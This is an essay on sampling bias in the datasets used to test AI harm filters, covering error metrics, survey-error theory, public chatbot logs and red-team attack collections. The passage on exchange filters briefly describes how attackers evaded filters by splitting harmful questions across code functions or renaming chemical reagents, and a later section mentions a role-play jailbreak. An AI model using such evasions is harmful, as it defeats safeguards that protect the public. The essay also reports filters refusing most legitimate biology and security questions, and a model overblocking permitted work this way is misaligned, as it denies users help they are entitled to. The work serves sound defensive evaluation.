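# Sampling bias in the datasets used to evaluate AI harm filters

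## What a harm filter is, and which conversations a test should stand for

A harm filter is a classifier that scores messages between people and an AI system for harmful content and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Companies use these filters on chatbots to stop people from getting help with tasks such as making malware or biological weapons, and they publish error rates, measured on test sets, as evidence that the filters work. Some test sets contain conversations that people had with a free demo. Others contain attacks by red-teamers, who try to break a system's safeguards so that its maker can fix them, or prompts that a researcher or a language model wrote for the test. None of these is a random sample of the conversations the filter handles in use, so its error rate in use may be higher or lower than its error rate on the test set. Survey researchers have studied this problem,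 called sampling bias, since the 1930s, and many of their methods apply here.

### What a filter reads, and how to count its errors

An input filter checks the user's message, an output filter checks the model's answer, and an exchange filter checks the answer together with the message that led to it. The AI company Anthropic used to pair an input filter with an output filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past both. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, so that no single piece looked harmful. Others told the model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents. An exchange filter is harder to fool this way because it checks the question and answer together. Testing it therefore requires answers as well as prompts.

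The operator chooses the threshold. Lowering it makes the filter flag more harmful conversations, but also more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one filter so that it would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A dataset can therefore affect how a filter behaves before anyone uses a dataset to evaluate it. Some filters stop the answer when they flag a conversation. In a cascade, a filter that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, about 10 percent of traffic went on to the second stage. Anyone who reports a flag rate for a cascade has to say which stage it refers to.

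As an invented example, suppose a filter processes 100,000 conversations in a week and we know whether each one is harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless | 398 | 99,102 | 99,500 |
| Total | 798 | 99,202 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of conversations that are harmful under the stated policy (here 0.5 percent). Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the filter flags (400 of 500, or 80 percent). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags (398 of 99,500, or 0.4 percent). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful (400 of 798, or about half). The flag rate is the share of all conversations that the filter flags (798 of 100,000, or about 0.8 percent). About half of the flags are mistakes, even though the filter flags only one harmless conversation in 250, because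 harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Precision therefore changes with prevalence even when the filter stays the same.

An operator can read the flag rate straight off the logs. The other rates need somebody to decide which conversations are harmful, so it is tempting to let the flag rate stand in for the false-positive rate. The two are connected:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

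Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05 percent on live traffic for their final system. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's public summary of the same work, calls this figure a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If harmful traffic is rare, the difference matters little, because the false-positive rate cannot exceed the flag rate divided by (1 − prevalence). But a low flag rate is no evidence about recall, since a filter that flagged nothing would have a flag rate of zero.

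### The chain from population to answer

Survey researchers' standard account of how an estimate goes wrong is called total survey error. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) describes it step by step. The researcher starts with a target population, the people she wants to make a claim about. She needs a sampling frame, a list she can draw from, such as a telephone directory. Coverage error arises when the frame omits part of the target population or includes things outside it. She then draws a sample, and selection error arises if some members of the frame were systematically less likely to be chosen. (Even a fair sample differs from the frame by chance, but that difference shrinks as the sample grows.) If the people who don't reply differ from those who do, there is nonresponse error. Untrue or badly recorded replies cause measurement error. Finally, she may reweight the replies so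 that each group has its proper share, and poor weights add adjustment error.

The standard illustration of sampling bias is the poll that the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly, ran before the 1936 presidential election. The magazine had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1916. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million straw ballots, mostly to names from telephone directories and car registration lists, and nearly 2.4 million came back. The poll's final count, which History Matters reproduces, was 1,293,669 for the Republican Alf Landon and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt had 42.9 percent of the two-party vote in the poll but won 62.5 percent in the election.

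Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, argues that the poll's error came mostly from nonresponse, not from the mailing list. Textbooks usually blame the list because people with cars and telephones in the Depression were richer and leaned Republican. Lusinchi used a Gallup poll of May 1937 that had asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot, whether they had returned it and how they had voted. After reweighting the 764 recipients, he estimated that the full mailing list would have given Roosevelt 56.6 percent. By that estimate, the list accounts for 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error and nonresponse for the other 13.7. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters had returned their ballots, compared with a fifth of Roosevelt's. The evidence is shaky because far more people claimed to have returned a ballot than really had, and Lusinchi had to assume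 that his correction for respondents also applied to nonrespondents. Peverill Squire had earlier analyzed the same Gallup poll without reweighting it, and attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. Both agree that the *Digest* would have picked the right winner if everyone on the list had responded.

A test set built from user complaints would repeat the *Digest*'s mistake, because people write in when a filter blocks them, but hardly anyone reports a harmful request that went through.

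Chance, Kerr and Palmer show in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* that the magazine's 1928 poll overstated the Republican share in every state, and by 5.1 points nationally. The Republican won so easily that the poll still picked the winner, which made the magazine's record more reassuring than it should have been. A biased test set could likewise rank two filters correctly for years while misstating both error rates.

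A larger dataset reduces random sampling error but doesn't correct bias. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) make this point about errors of both representation and measurement in *balance*, a guide to Meta's software for reweighting samples. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) cites research on web surveys in which large convenience samples still had selection error.

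For a harm filter, the links look like this:

| Link | Error | Example in a filter test |
|---|---|---|
| Target population to frame | Coverage | The team can draw only on logs from the consumer app, but the claim also covers business customers |
| Frame to sample | Selection | Staff find conversations by keyword, so requests in slang rarely get in |
| Sample to usable conversations | Nonresponse | Some users have deleted their conversations or refused review, perhaps more often when they had something to hide |
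| Conversation to label | Measurement | Annotators misread a conversation or apply the policy differently |
| Labelled sample to estimate | Adjustment | The weights correct for language when the filter's errors depend on topic |

Measurement error probably deserves more attention than it gets, because many teams now use language models as annotators. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge whether each of 141 responses from a safety benchmark was safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and disagreements over particular items added another 16.7 percent. Collecting more items does not reduce the variance that comes from differences between judges. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard error was 53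 to 70 percent smaller than one that accounted for choices such as which model to use as a judge. The judges graded a model's answers and the study involved no filter, but the labelling task is nearly the same. Messing measures only consistency, so the judges could agree and still be wrong.

Sen and colleagues adapted the survey framework to the traces that people leave on online platforms, and conversation logs are such traces. A platform's design and rules affect what people write there, and users who expect strict moderation censor themselves. Logs from a product with a visible filter would therefore probably contain fewer blatantly harmful requests than logs from an unfiltered demo, even if the same people used both.

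Machine learning practitioners often divide one dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, describe the error on such held-out data as a valid estimate of the error on new data. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, however, hold that the test gives only internal validity because both parts come from the same source, meaning that it shows the model learned the patterns in that source but not how it will do elsewhere.

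Puts and colleagues borrow an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A bolt manufacturer can ask how many bolts in a particular box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine produces on average. Checking every bolt in the box fully answers the first question but only partly answers the second. Similarly, a company that labelled every conversation from last month would know exactly how its filter had done that month, but would still need an argument that next month will be similar. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarizes the US standards institute's guidance on AI benchmarks, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy across the wider set of questions like them. The estimate for the wider set has a larger margin of error.

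### Writing down the target population

All of this assumes that somebody has defined the target population, a step that is easy to skip for harm filters. A usable definition specifies the unit, product, languages, period, exclusions and harm policy. For example, the target population might be all conversations in English or Spanish on a company's consumer app in September, excluding staff accounts and automated tests, judged under the current version of the company's weapons policy.

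The product and use being tested can affect a filter's measured refusal rate more than anything else. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Vals AI ran Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the model refused nearly 100 percent of the biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35 percent. These figures describe different sets of requests, and neither is the rate at which the filter interferes with an ordinary user's requests. The rate can also change when the filter is updated. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. An update in August cut those diversions by about 85 percent, so a rate measured before then does not describe the updated filter.

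The harm policy determines which of a filter's decisions count as errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an input filter, argues that a policy can't define harm by topic alone, because categories such as cyber abuse and self-harm also contain legitimate requests. Its written policy therefore lists both the behavior to block and the contexts to allow, such as journalism and victim support. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign. One of the middle classes, low-risk dual use, includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic does not consider these requests highly concerning but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. If the tester's policy classifies routine scans as harmless, each one blocked is a false positive. The definition of harm has to come from outside the filter, because if the tester counts whatever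 the filter is meant to block as harmful, the false-positive rate drops even though the filter hasn't changed.

The choice of unit can change an error rate tenfold. In another example with invented counts, 100 users are all harmless. Ninety-nine of them send 10 messages each, and the filter wrongly flags one message from each of nine of them. The hundredth is a crime novelist who sends 1,010 messages, of which the filter wrongly flags 101.

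- Per message, the false-positive rate is 110 in 2,000, or 5.5 percent. Without the novelist it would be 0.9 percent.
- Ten users in 100 have had at least one message wrongly flagged, which is 10 percent.
- If one works out each user's own error rate and averages them, the result is 1 percent.

All three figures are correct. The per-message rate suits someone planning how many appeals to handle, and the share of users affected suits someone worried about losing customers. The 2,000 messages are also much weaker evidence than 2,000 messages from 2,000 people would be. Sen and colleagues warn that a researcher who collects only traces cannot assume that each one comes independently from a different person. Real traffic can be very lopsided. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Anthropic expected one safeguard, separate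 from its harm filters, to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

Counting by conversation, as the definitions above do, falls between the two, and the rate per conversation cannot be calculated from the rate per message alone. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent of messages and every conversation has 40 messages, the share of conversations with a false flag could be anywhere from 0.1 to 4 percent, depending on how concentrated the false flags are in the same conversations.

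### Three claims, three samples

A company might want to claim that its filter rarely blocks harmless users, catches most ordinary harmful use, or withstands people who are trying to defeat it. Each claim needs its own sample. ARIA, an evaluation program at NIST, is divided in a similar way, with separate stages for model testing, red-teaming and field tests with human users, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

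For the claim about harmless users, the natural choice is a random sample of deployed traffic (all the conversations that the filter processes in the product). Nearly all of this traffic is harmless, so most of the sample is useful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's earlier filters, used 5,000 random conversations from the company's chatbot and found that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of about 19 refused conversations. Treated as a simple count, 19 in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

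The same 5,000 conversations would provide little evidence about how well the filter catches ordinary harmful use, meaning requests from people who want something harmful and ask for it directly. At a prevalence of 0.5 percent, the sample would contain about 25 such conversations. If the filter flagged 20, the estimate of recall would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 61 to 91. Reading only the flagged conversations would not solve this, because the harmful ones that the filter missed are all among the rest. The tester needs many more harmful conversations, and they need to resemble real ones.

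Resistance to attack differs from an ordinary error rate because it is hard to say what the attempts are a sample of. Cunningham and colleagues measured it by offering a bounty to people who could break their filters and counting serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the final system, but people with more time, better tools or a larger reward would have made different attempts. In tests of an earlier version, no attack from the bounty program got the system to answer all the target questions in detail. Expert red-teamers outside the program did find attacks on that same version that worked universally, with a lot of effort and some automated tools.

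If the population is defined as all the attacks that people will make on the product, it depends on the filter, because attackers drop what fails and share what works. Deming's bolts, by contrast, do not change when an inspector learns to spot the defective ones. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025), a theoretical paper on rules for decisions such as hiring and admissions, includes this dependence in its model. It writes the share of people whom a rule selects as π\*(δ) · TPR + (1 − π\*(δ)) · FPR, where δ is the rule, TPR is recall and FPR is the false-positive rate. This is the same equation as for the flag rate, except that the prevalence π\* now depends on the rule. With a harm filter, the wording of the attacks changes as well as their number, so recall on last month's attacks does not predict recall on attacks that people design after studying the filter.

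A tester can still report what a given group of attackers achieved with a given amount of time, access and money, and can measure recall on a fixed list of attacks if they don't extend the claim beyond that list. Anthropic's draft framework for jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards) grades each technique by severity instead of using rates. One of its four scales measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique scores zero on that scale while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score once it is public. Publication can therefore change the mix of attacks on a filter overnight, even if the filter stays the same.

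## Conversations from free demos and volunteers

AI companies rarely let outsiders sample their logs, so researchers who want to test a filter on real conversations mostly use ones that people made public or allowed others to publish. Four such collections are ToxicChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and ShareChat. Their contributors joined by trying a free chatbot or posting a link, rather than being chosen at random. Survey researchers call this self-selection, and it means that a conversation's chance of inclusion may depend on its topic.

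### How conversations got in

ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M come from the same website, where university researchers let anyone try an open chatbot model called Vicuna. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled the opening messages that visitors sent over two weeks and labelled each one as toxic or not. The site later added other models and a leaderboard, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million of its conversations as *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in return for permission to publish the chats. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *ShareChat* by searching the Internet Archive for the public links that people create when they share conversations from commercial chatbots, rather than by running a chatbot themselves.

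| | ToxicChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Any visitor, anonymously | Any visitor, without registering | Any visitor, without an account | Anyone whose share link was in the archive |
| What they got | Free use of Vicuna | Free use of many models | Free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Nothing beyond the product they already used |
| What they agreed to | A notice that the site collects chats and may distribute them | Terms of use that allow release | A consent form, then a second prompt about publication | Making the conversation public |
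| Which models answered | Vicuna | 25 models, with Vicuna-13B in about half the conversations | GPT-3.5 (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | ChatGPT (72%), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude |
| Dates | March 30 to April 12, 2023 | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Size | 10,166 opening messages | 1 million conversations | 1.04 million conversations | 142,808 conversations |
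| What the makers took out | Non-English messages, prompts under three words, personal details | Conversations with personal information | Personal details, plus 14,743 conversations kept for a benchmark | Personal details |

Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations on purpose, but they tried to drop every conversation that contained personal information (last row). That probably also removed requests to harass or track down a particular private person, so the dataset is a poor test of whether a filter catches such requests.

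WildChat also has a later, larger version. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), its open edition contains 3.20 million conversations and leaves out another 1.54 million, nearly a third of the total, that the makers classed as toxic. At this scale the sorting was presumably automatic, so the harmful conversations still in the open edition are mostly ones that a classifier missed. A similar filter would miss them too, and its recall would look very low. Its false-positive rate would also look too low, because the sorting removed harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones. The sorting was not perfect either. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes further cleaning of the supposedly non-toxic part, which included removing the output of one prolific user who wrote about characters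 from a video game.

The age of the models is a problem for any filter that reads answers as well as prompts, because Vicuna's answers from 2023 are unlike those of a current model. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts and having another model answer them. This works for the opening message, but the user's later messages respond to what the old model said.

### Who turns up too often, and who is missing

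Zheng and colleagues believe that most of their visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Ai2, the institute that hosts WildChat, describes WildChat's users as mainly developers and others connected to IT. Zhao and colleagues add that people shared the link on Reddit. These are impressions, since visitors didn't have to register.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared the larger version of WildChat with the logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6 percent of WildChat but only 3.5 percent of Copilot. Programming made up 14.5 percent of WildChat and 5.1 percent of Copilot, while travel made up 0.6 percent and 3.2 percent. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, but only loosely. Copilot isn't a neutral standard, because it was tied to a search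 engine and the logs cover only its English interface during part of 2024. The comparison is good evidence that WildChat differs from one mainstream product, but weaker evidence about how it differs from others.

The public datasets also differ from each other. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, found a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A filter for chemical weapons could easily have different false-positive rates on these two datasets.

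Some of the "users" are probably scripts. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later WildChat data, caused by many prompts that used the same template for jobs such as translation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* removed conversations with very common openings, which cut the English part of the open edition from about 1,017,000 conversations to 248,000. A filter's decision on one of these templates counts many times, like its decisions on the novelist in the earlier example, so the measured false-positive rate could be too high or too low.

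The harmful part of the data is even more repetitive. Zhao and colleagues found that only 211 users accounted for 3,903 uses of a single jailbreak prompt, which tells the model to play an unrestricted character called Narotica. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) counted 6,403 messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M that matched their list of jailbreak phrases, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts. The subject matter is also narrow. OpenAI's moderation tool, a free classifier for harmful text, put 88.5 percent of WildChat's toxic user messages in its sexual category. A company whose filter targets malware or biological weapons would learn very little about the filter's recall from these messages.

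The amount of harmful content a demo attracts also depends on which models it offers. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 23 percent of conversations with Vicuna-33B contained a user message that the moderation tool had flagged, compared with 3 percent for Vicuna-13B, the site's default. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54 to 7.21 percent across 24 models. To test whether some models provoked abuse or abusive people sought them out, they separated each user's first message, written before the model had replied, from the later ones. The share flagged varied more between models for first messages (about 15-fold, after removing duplicates) than for later ones (about 7-fold). They conclude that most of the variation comes from who each model attracts. The release does not show whether a visitor chose the model or the site assigned it at random,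 so some of the effect could come from the same people writing different prompts for different models.

ShareChat is self-selected in a different way, because people decide whether to publish a conversation after seeing how it went. Yan and colleagues expect people to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. According to the notes to *sharetrawl*, a 2026 extension of ShareChat with 244,484 conversations, people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous." Both descriptions are plausible, but they imply different things about harmful content. People may well post a conversation in which they got a chatbot to say something appalling, but they are unlikely to post one that gave them useful help with a crime.

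None of these studies ran the same filter on both a public collection and a commercial product's traffic, so the directions of error in the next table are all inferred. Each inference is based on a difference in the mix of conversations, and the last column shows whether anyone has measured that difference.

| Feature of the data | Recall on the dataset, compared with use | False-positive rate on the dataset, compared with use | Is the difference in the mix measured? |
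|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists test limits with well-known jailbreaks | Too high if the filter's makers trained it on those jailbreaks, perhaps too low otherwise | Too high, because more harmless requests are borderline | Partly: repetition counted within the datasets |
| Demo users are anonymous | Too high, because people ask more bluntly | Too high, because more legal fiction is close to the line | No |
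| Little paid, business or tool-using work | Too high, because little harm is hidden in long files or code | Too low, because few security or biology professionals take part | Partly: topics compared with Copilot |
| People keep sensitive matters out of chats that others may publish | Unclear | Too low, because frank but harmless talk about suicide, abuse or illness is scarce | No |
| People choose which conversations to share | Too high, because people hide their serious attempts | Too low, for the same reason as in the row above | No |

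The direction of the bias in false positives varies between rows, and the net effect probably depends on the product. For a companion app full of romantic role-play, a demo dataset might give roughly the right false-positive rate. For a coding assistant that companies use, I expect the demo's rate to be too low, since the filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions in one professional benchmark. In most rows, the bias makes recall too high, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because those rows all rest on the same guess that blunt requests are easier to catch.

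### How ToxicChat got its labels

ToxicChat has a second selection problem, which arose after the conversations were collected. Four of the researchers labelled a trial set of 720 messages and found that 7.22 percent were toxic. To avoid reading thousands of harmless messages, they then used Perspective, an existing tool that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They recorded any message that scored below about 0.037 as harmless without reading it.

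| Group | Messages | Who decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, below the cut-off | 4,668 | Perspective's score alone, always "harmless" |
| First stage, the rest | 2,931 | People |
| Second stage, added later | 2,756 | People |
| Total | 10,355 | |

After some final removals, 10,166 messages remained. Lin and colleagues say in their announcement of the dataset that people had labelled 5,634 of these. The paper puts the overall toxic share at 7.10 percent, or about 722 messages. All 722 must be in the part that people labelled, because every message in the other part is harmless by definition. The toxic share in the human-labelled part is therefore 722 in 5,634, or 12.8 percent. (The announcement gives an overall share of 7.18 percent, which would make it 13.0.)

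Lin and colleagues then tested several filters, Perspective among them, and report that they calculated the scores only on the human-labelled part of the test half. This means that Perspective helped to choose its own exam. For the test, Perspective counted as flagging a message if its score reached 0.7, so it would not have flagged a single one of the messages that it had cleared at 0.037. Leaving those messages out has three effects:

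- Any toxic message among them is one that Perspective missed, so its recall comes out too high.
- The harmless ones are all correct decisions, so its false-positive rate comes out too high. The full dataset has about 9,440 harmless messages and the human-labelled part about 4,910, so the rate nearly doubles.
- Its precision does not change, because precision depends only on flagged messages.

Other filters may have wrongly flagged some of the messages that Perspective cleared. The test leaves out those mistakes, so it may overstate the other filters' precision but not Perspective's.

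The researchers defend the cut-off by noting that it missed only 1 of the 48 toxic messages in the trial. (A toxic share of 7.22 percent in 720 messages implies 52, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) One in 48 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11 percent, and they chose the cut-off on the same 720 messages, which would tend to make the miss rate look lower than it is. Even so, the defence is mostly sound for recall. Perspective's recall on ToxicChat was 2.7 percent, and if the cut-off had hidden 11 percent of all toxic messages, the true figure would be 2.4 percent. Testing on the likely harmless messages would, however, affect the measured false-positive rate, contrary to Lin and colleagues' claim that it would have "little to no effect" on judging a model's overall quality.

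A direct check would have been to read a random sample of the messages that Perspective cleared. The maker of *sharetrawl* did something similar. To label that dataset for harm, a weaker model screens the conversations and a stronger one judges those that get through. As a check, the stronger model also judged 2,000 conversations that the weaker one had rejected, and it flagged one. This puts a much tighter limit on the rate of missed harm than 1 in 48, but it measures agreement between two models, with no person involved.

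One row of ToxicChat's published results also doesn't fit the description of the test. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, has a reported recall of 77.3 percent and a precision of 6.3 percent. The human-labelled part of the test half should contain about 2,800 messages, of which about 360 are toxic. HateBERT would have caught roughly 280 of them, and at 6.3 percent precision it must have flagged more than 4,400 messages in total, which is more than the human-labelled part should contain. The numbers would be possible if this row covered the whole test half of about 5,080 messages, or the table may contain an error. Either way, the HateBERT row is not safe to compare with the others.

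The 2023 ToxicChat scores are too old to be evidence about current filters. That year, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7 percent of the dataset's toxic messages and had an F1 score of 20.6. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 100.) *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) lists F1 scores of 61.4 for OpenAI's tool and 82.2 for a classifier called ToxicChat-T5-Large, on a later release of the dataset.

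### Three toxicity rates from one tool

According to several of these papers, OpenAI's moderation tool flags 6.05 percent of user messages in WildChat, 3.08 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.9 percent in ShareChat. Yan and colleagues take ShareChat's lower rate as a sign that it is less toxic than the older collections.

WildChat probably does contain more of the content this tool is designed to detect than the other two datasets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity is the reason, but it can't be the only one because LMSYS-Chat-1M was anonymous too. The gap between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat is too small to interpret. Zhao and colleagues calculated the LMSYS figure from only 1,000 sampled examples, which leaves a margin of error of at least 0.7 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues counted the flags included with LMSYS-Chat-1M and found them on 3.65 percent of all English user messages.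 The tool has also changed over time. Zheng and colleagues already mentioned two versions in 2023, and Yan and colleagues applied it to conversations from as late as October 2025.

More importantly, these are flag rates, not prevalences, because they also depend on the tool's errors. For example, 7 percent of the 10,166 messages in ToxicChat are toxic, but OpenAI's tool would have flagged only about 100 messages, or 1 percent. This estimate uses the recall and precision that Lin and colleagues reported, and assumes that the tool made no mistakes on the messages Perspective had cleared.

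Adding a second detector helps, and it shows how much the first one misses. On WildChat, Zhao and colleagues ran the moderation tool alongside an open classifier called Detoxify, which flagged 8.12 percent of user messages. Both tools flagged the same 3.73 percent of messages, and at least one tool flagged 10.46 percent. When the researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic. Zeng and colleagues had one author read 29 messages that neither of their two detectors had flagged, and four were cases that both had missed. The sample is tiny, but even the low end of the 95 percent interval for the share missed, 5.5 percent, would mean that the detectors missed about as many cases as they flagged.

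The detectors also measure different kinds of harm. On *sharetrawl*, four of them flagged between 1.69 and 4.80 percent of messages, though they had not all covered the same conversations. The dataset's main harm labels, which apply to whole conversations, include misinformation for 84 percent of the flagged conversations. In WildChat, the flagged messages were mostly sexual. Comparing the two datasets' percentages as rates of "toxicity" would therefore be misleading. Rates also depend on the unit counted. In ShareChat, 2.9 percent of user messages were flagged, but 6.8 percent of conversations contained at least one flagged user message.

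### The case for using them anyway

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that traffic from larger services such as ChatGPT would better reflect the range of users and languages, but say they had no access to it. Most researchers still lack that access, and the alternatives can be much worse. When Zhao and colleagues ran the moderation tool on two other datasets, it flagged 0.01 percent of user messages in Alpaca, whose prompts a model generated, and 0.00 percent in Dolly, whose prompts experts wrote. These datasets therefore contain almost no examples of how real users phrase harmful requests.

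Tests on real conversations also revealed a failure that older test sets had hidden. Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on several datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The version trained on a combination of six older datasets, which included tweets and film reviews, had an F1 score of 42.7, while the version trained on ToxicChat scored 72.1. People ask chatbots questions and give them instructions, and a request for something vile can be polite. This comparison is one of the few direct measurements of how a dataset's source affects a filter. ToxicChat's own source also matters, because the higher-scoring version was trained on messages from the same website and the same two weeks as the test messages, so its score may not carry over to another product.

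The other big advantage is that anyone can check the data. Hicke and Tomlinson were able to download WildChat and show that it is unusual, but nobody outside Microsoft can do the same with the Copilot logs. Because the data is public, two companies can also test their filters on the same conversations.

Yan and colleagues recommend using consent-based and shared collections together because each is biased in a different way. This seems right to me, but the choice of collections matters. ToxicChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat all come from free demos that opened in spring 2023 and didn't require a name, so similar results on all three are not much stronger evidence than a result on one. Similar results on WildChat and ShareChat would be more convincing, because WildChat depends on who wanted a free chatbot and ShareChat on what people were willing to show others. Neither is likely to contain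 many of the confidential documents and long automated tasks that companies give their AI systems, so a tester would need a different source for those.

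## Red-team attacks and collections of hard cases

Free demos attract few serious attempts to get dangerous help, so AI companies recruit red-teamers to make such attempts. A company gives each red-teamer a goal, such as getting answers to a list of forbidden questions, and pays by the hour, by the task or through a bounty for success. The red-teamer then attacks the same system repeatedly. The goal, the payment scheme and the repetition all affect the data. For example, people who earn a fixed sum per task have a reason to write many quick attacks, while people competing for a bounty have a reason to keep refining one promising approach.

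### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published 38,961 attacks that 324 crowdworkers in the United States made on Anthropic's early chatbots between November 2021 and June 2022. The researchers recruited 307 of the workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. The other 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. The researchers told the workers to make the assistant behave badly, but let them choose their own topics and avoid any they found too upsetting. Each worker got a model at random without knowing which one, but 46 percent of the attacks were on a single model because the researchers wanted extra training data from it.

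Only 115 of the 324 workers answered a demographic survey. Of these, 94 were white and one was Hispanic, and nobody gave an age under 25. Almost two-thirds had a college degree, compared with about a third of the US population. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can link the answers to the attacks or reweight the attacks by age or education. Reweighting might not help anyway, because a crowd that matched the census would represent the general public rather than the people who attack a product.

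The gaps in subject matter are more serious for anyone testing a filter. None of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues observed involved writing code, and Anthropic's own staff had found successful types of attack that do not appear in the dataset. Reviewers sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics, while self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. Letting workers avoid upsetting topics was decent, but it probably made the worst material scarcer. Reviewers also often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. When the question was reduced to yes or no, their agreement was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

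Since the red-teamers were all trying to cause trouble, the dataset contains almost no ordinary harmless conversations. Researchers can't use it to estimate a useful false-positive rate, however many attacks it contains.

### How much 39,000 attacks are worth

About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Some saved time by reusing a template with small changes. Attacks by the same person tend to resemble each other, so a filter that catches one is more likely to catch the others.

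Survey statisticians have a formula for how much this weakens the evidence, because they often interview several people in the same household or village. Suppose that each of *k* people writes *m* attacks, and that the result of each attack (caught or missed) has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two attacks by the same person. The sum of one person's results has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of attacks. Adding up the *k* people and dividing by the square of the total number of attacks gives

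variance of the average = (σ² / *km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance for *km* independent attacks, and the part in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attacks that would give an equally precise estimate.

In Anthropic's dataset, 324 people wrote about 120 attacks each on average. If ρ, the correlation between attacks by the same person, is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.05, or about 7, and the 39,000 attacks carry about as much information as 5,600 independent ones. Doubling the number of people would double this effective sample size, but doubling the number of attacks from the same people would raise it only to about 6,000. More attacks from those people could never raise it above 324/ρ, or 6,480.

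This calculation assumes that everyone wrote the same number of attacks. If they didn't, *m* becomes the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts, which gives more weight to people who wrote more attacks. If 50 people wrote 80 percent of the attacks in equal shares and the other 274 wrote the rest in equal shares, *m* rises from 120 to about 504 and the effective sample size falls to about 1,500.

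| Assumed correlation ρ | Everyone wrote the same number | 50 people wrote 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17,800 | 6,500 |
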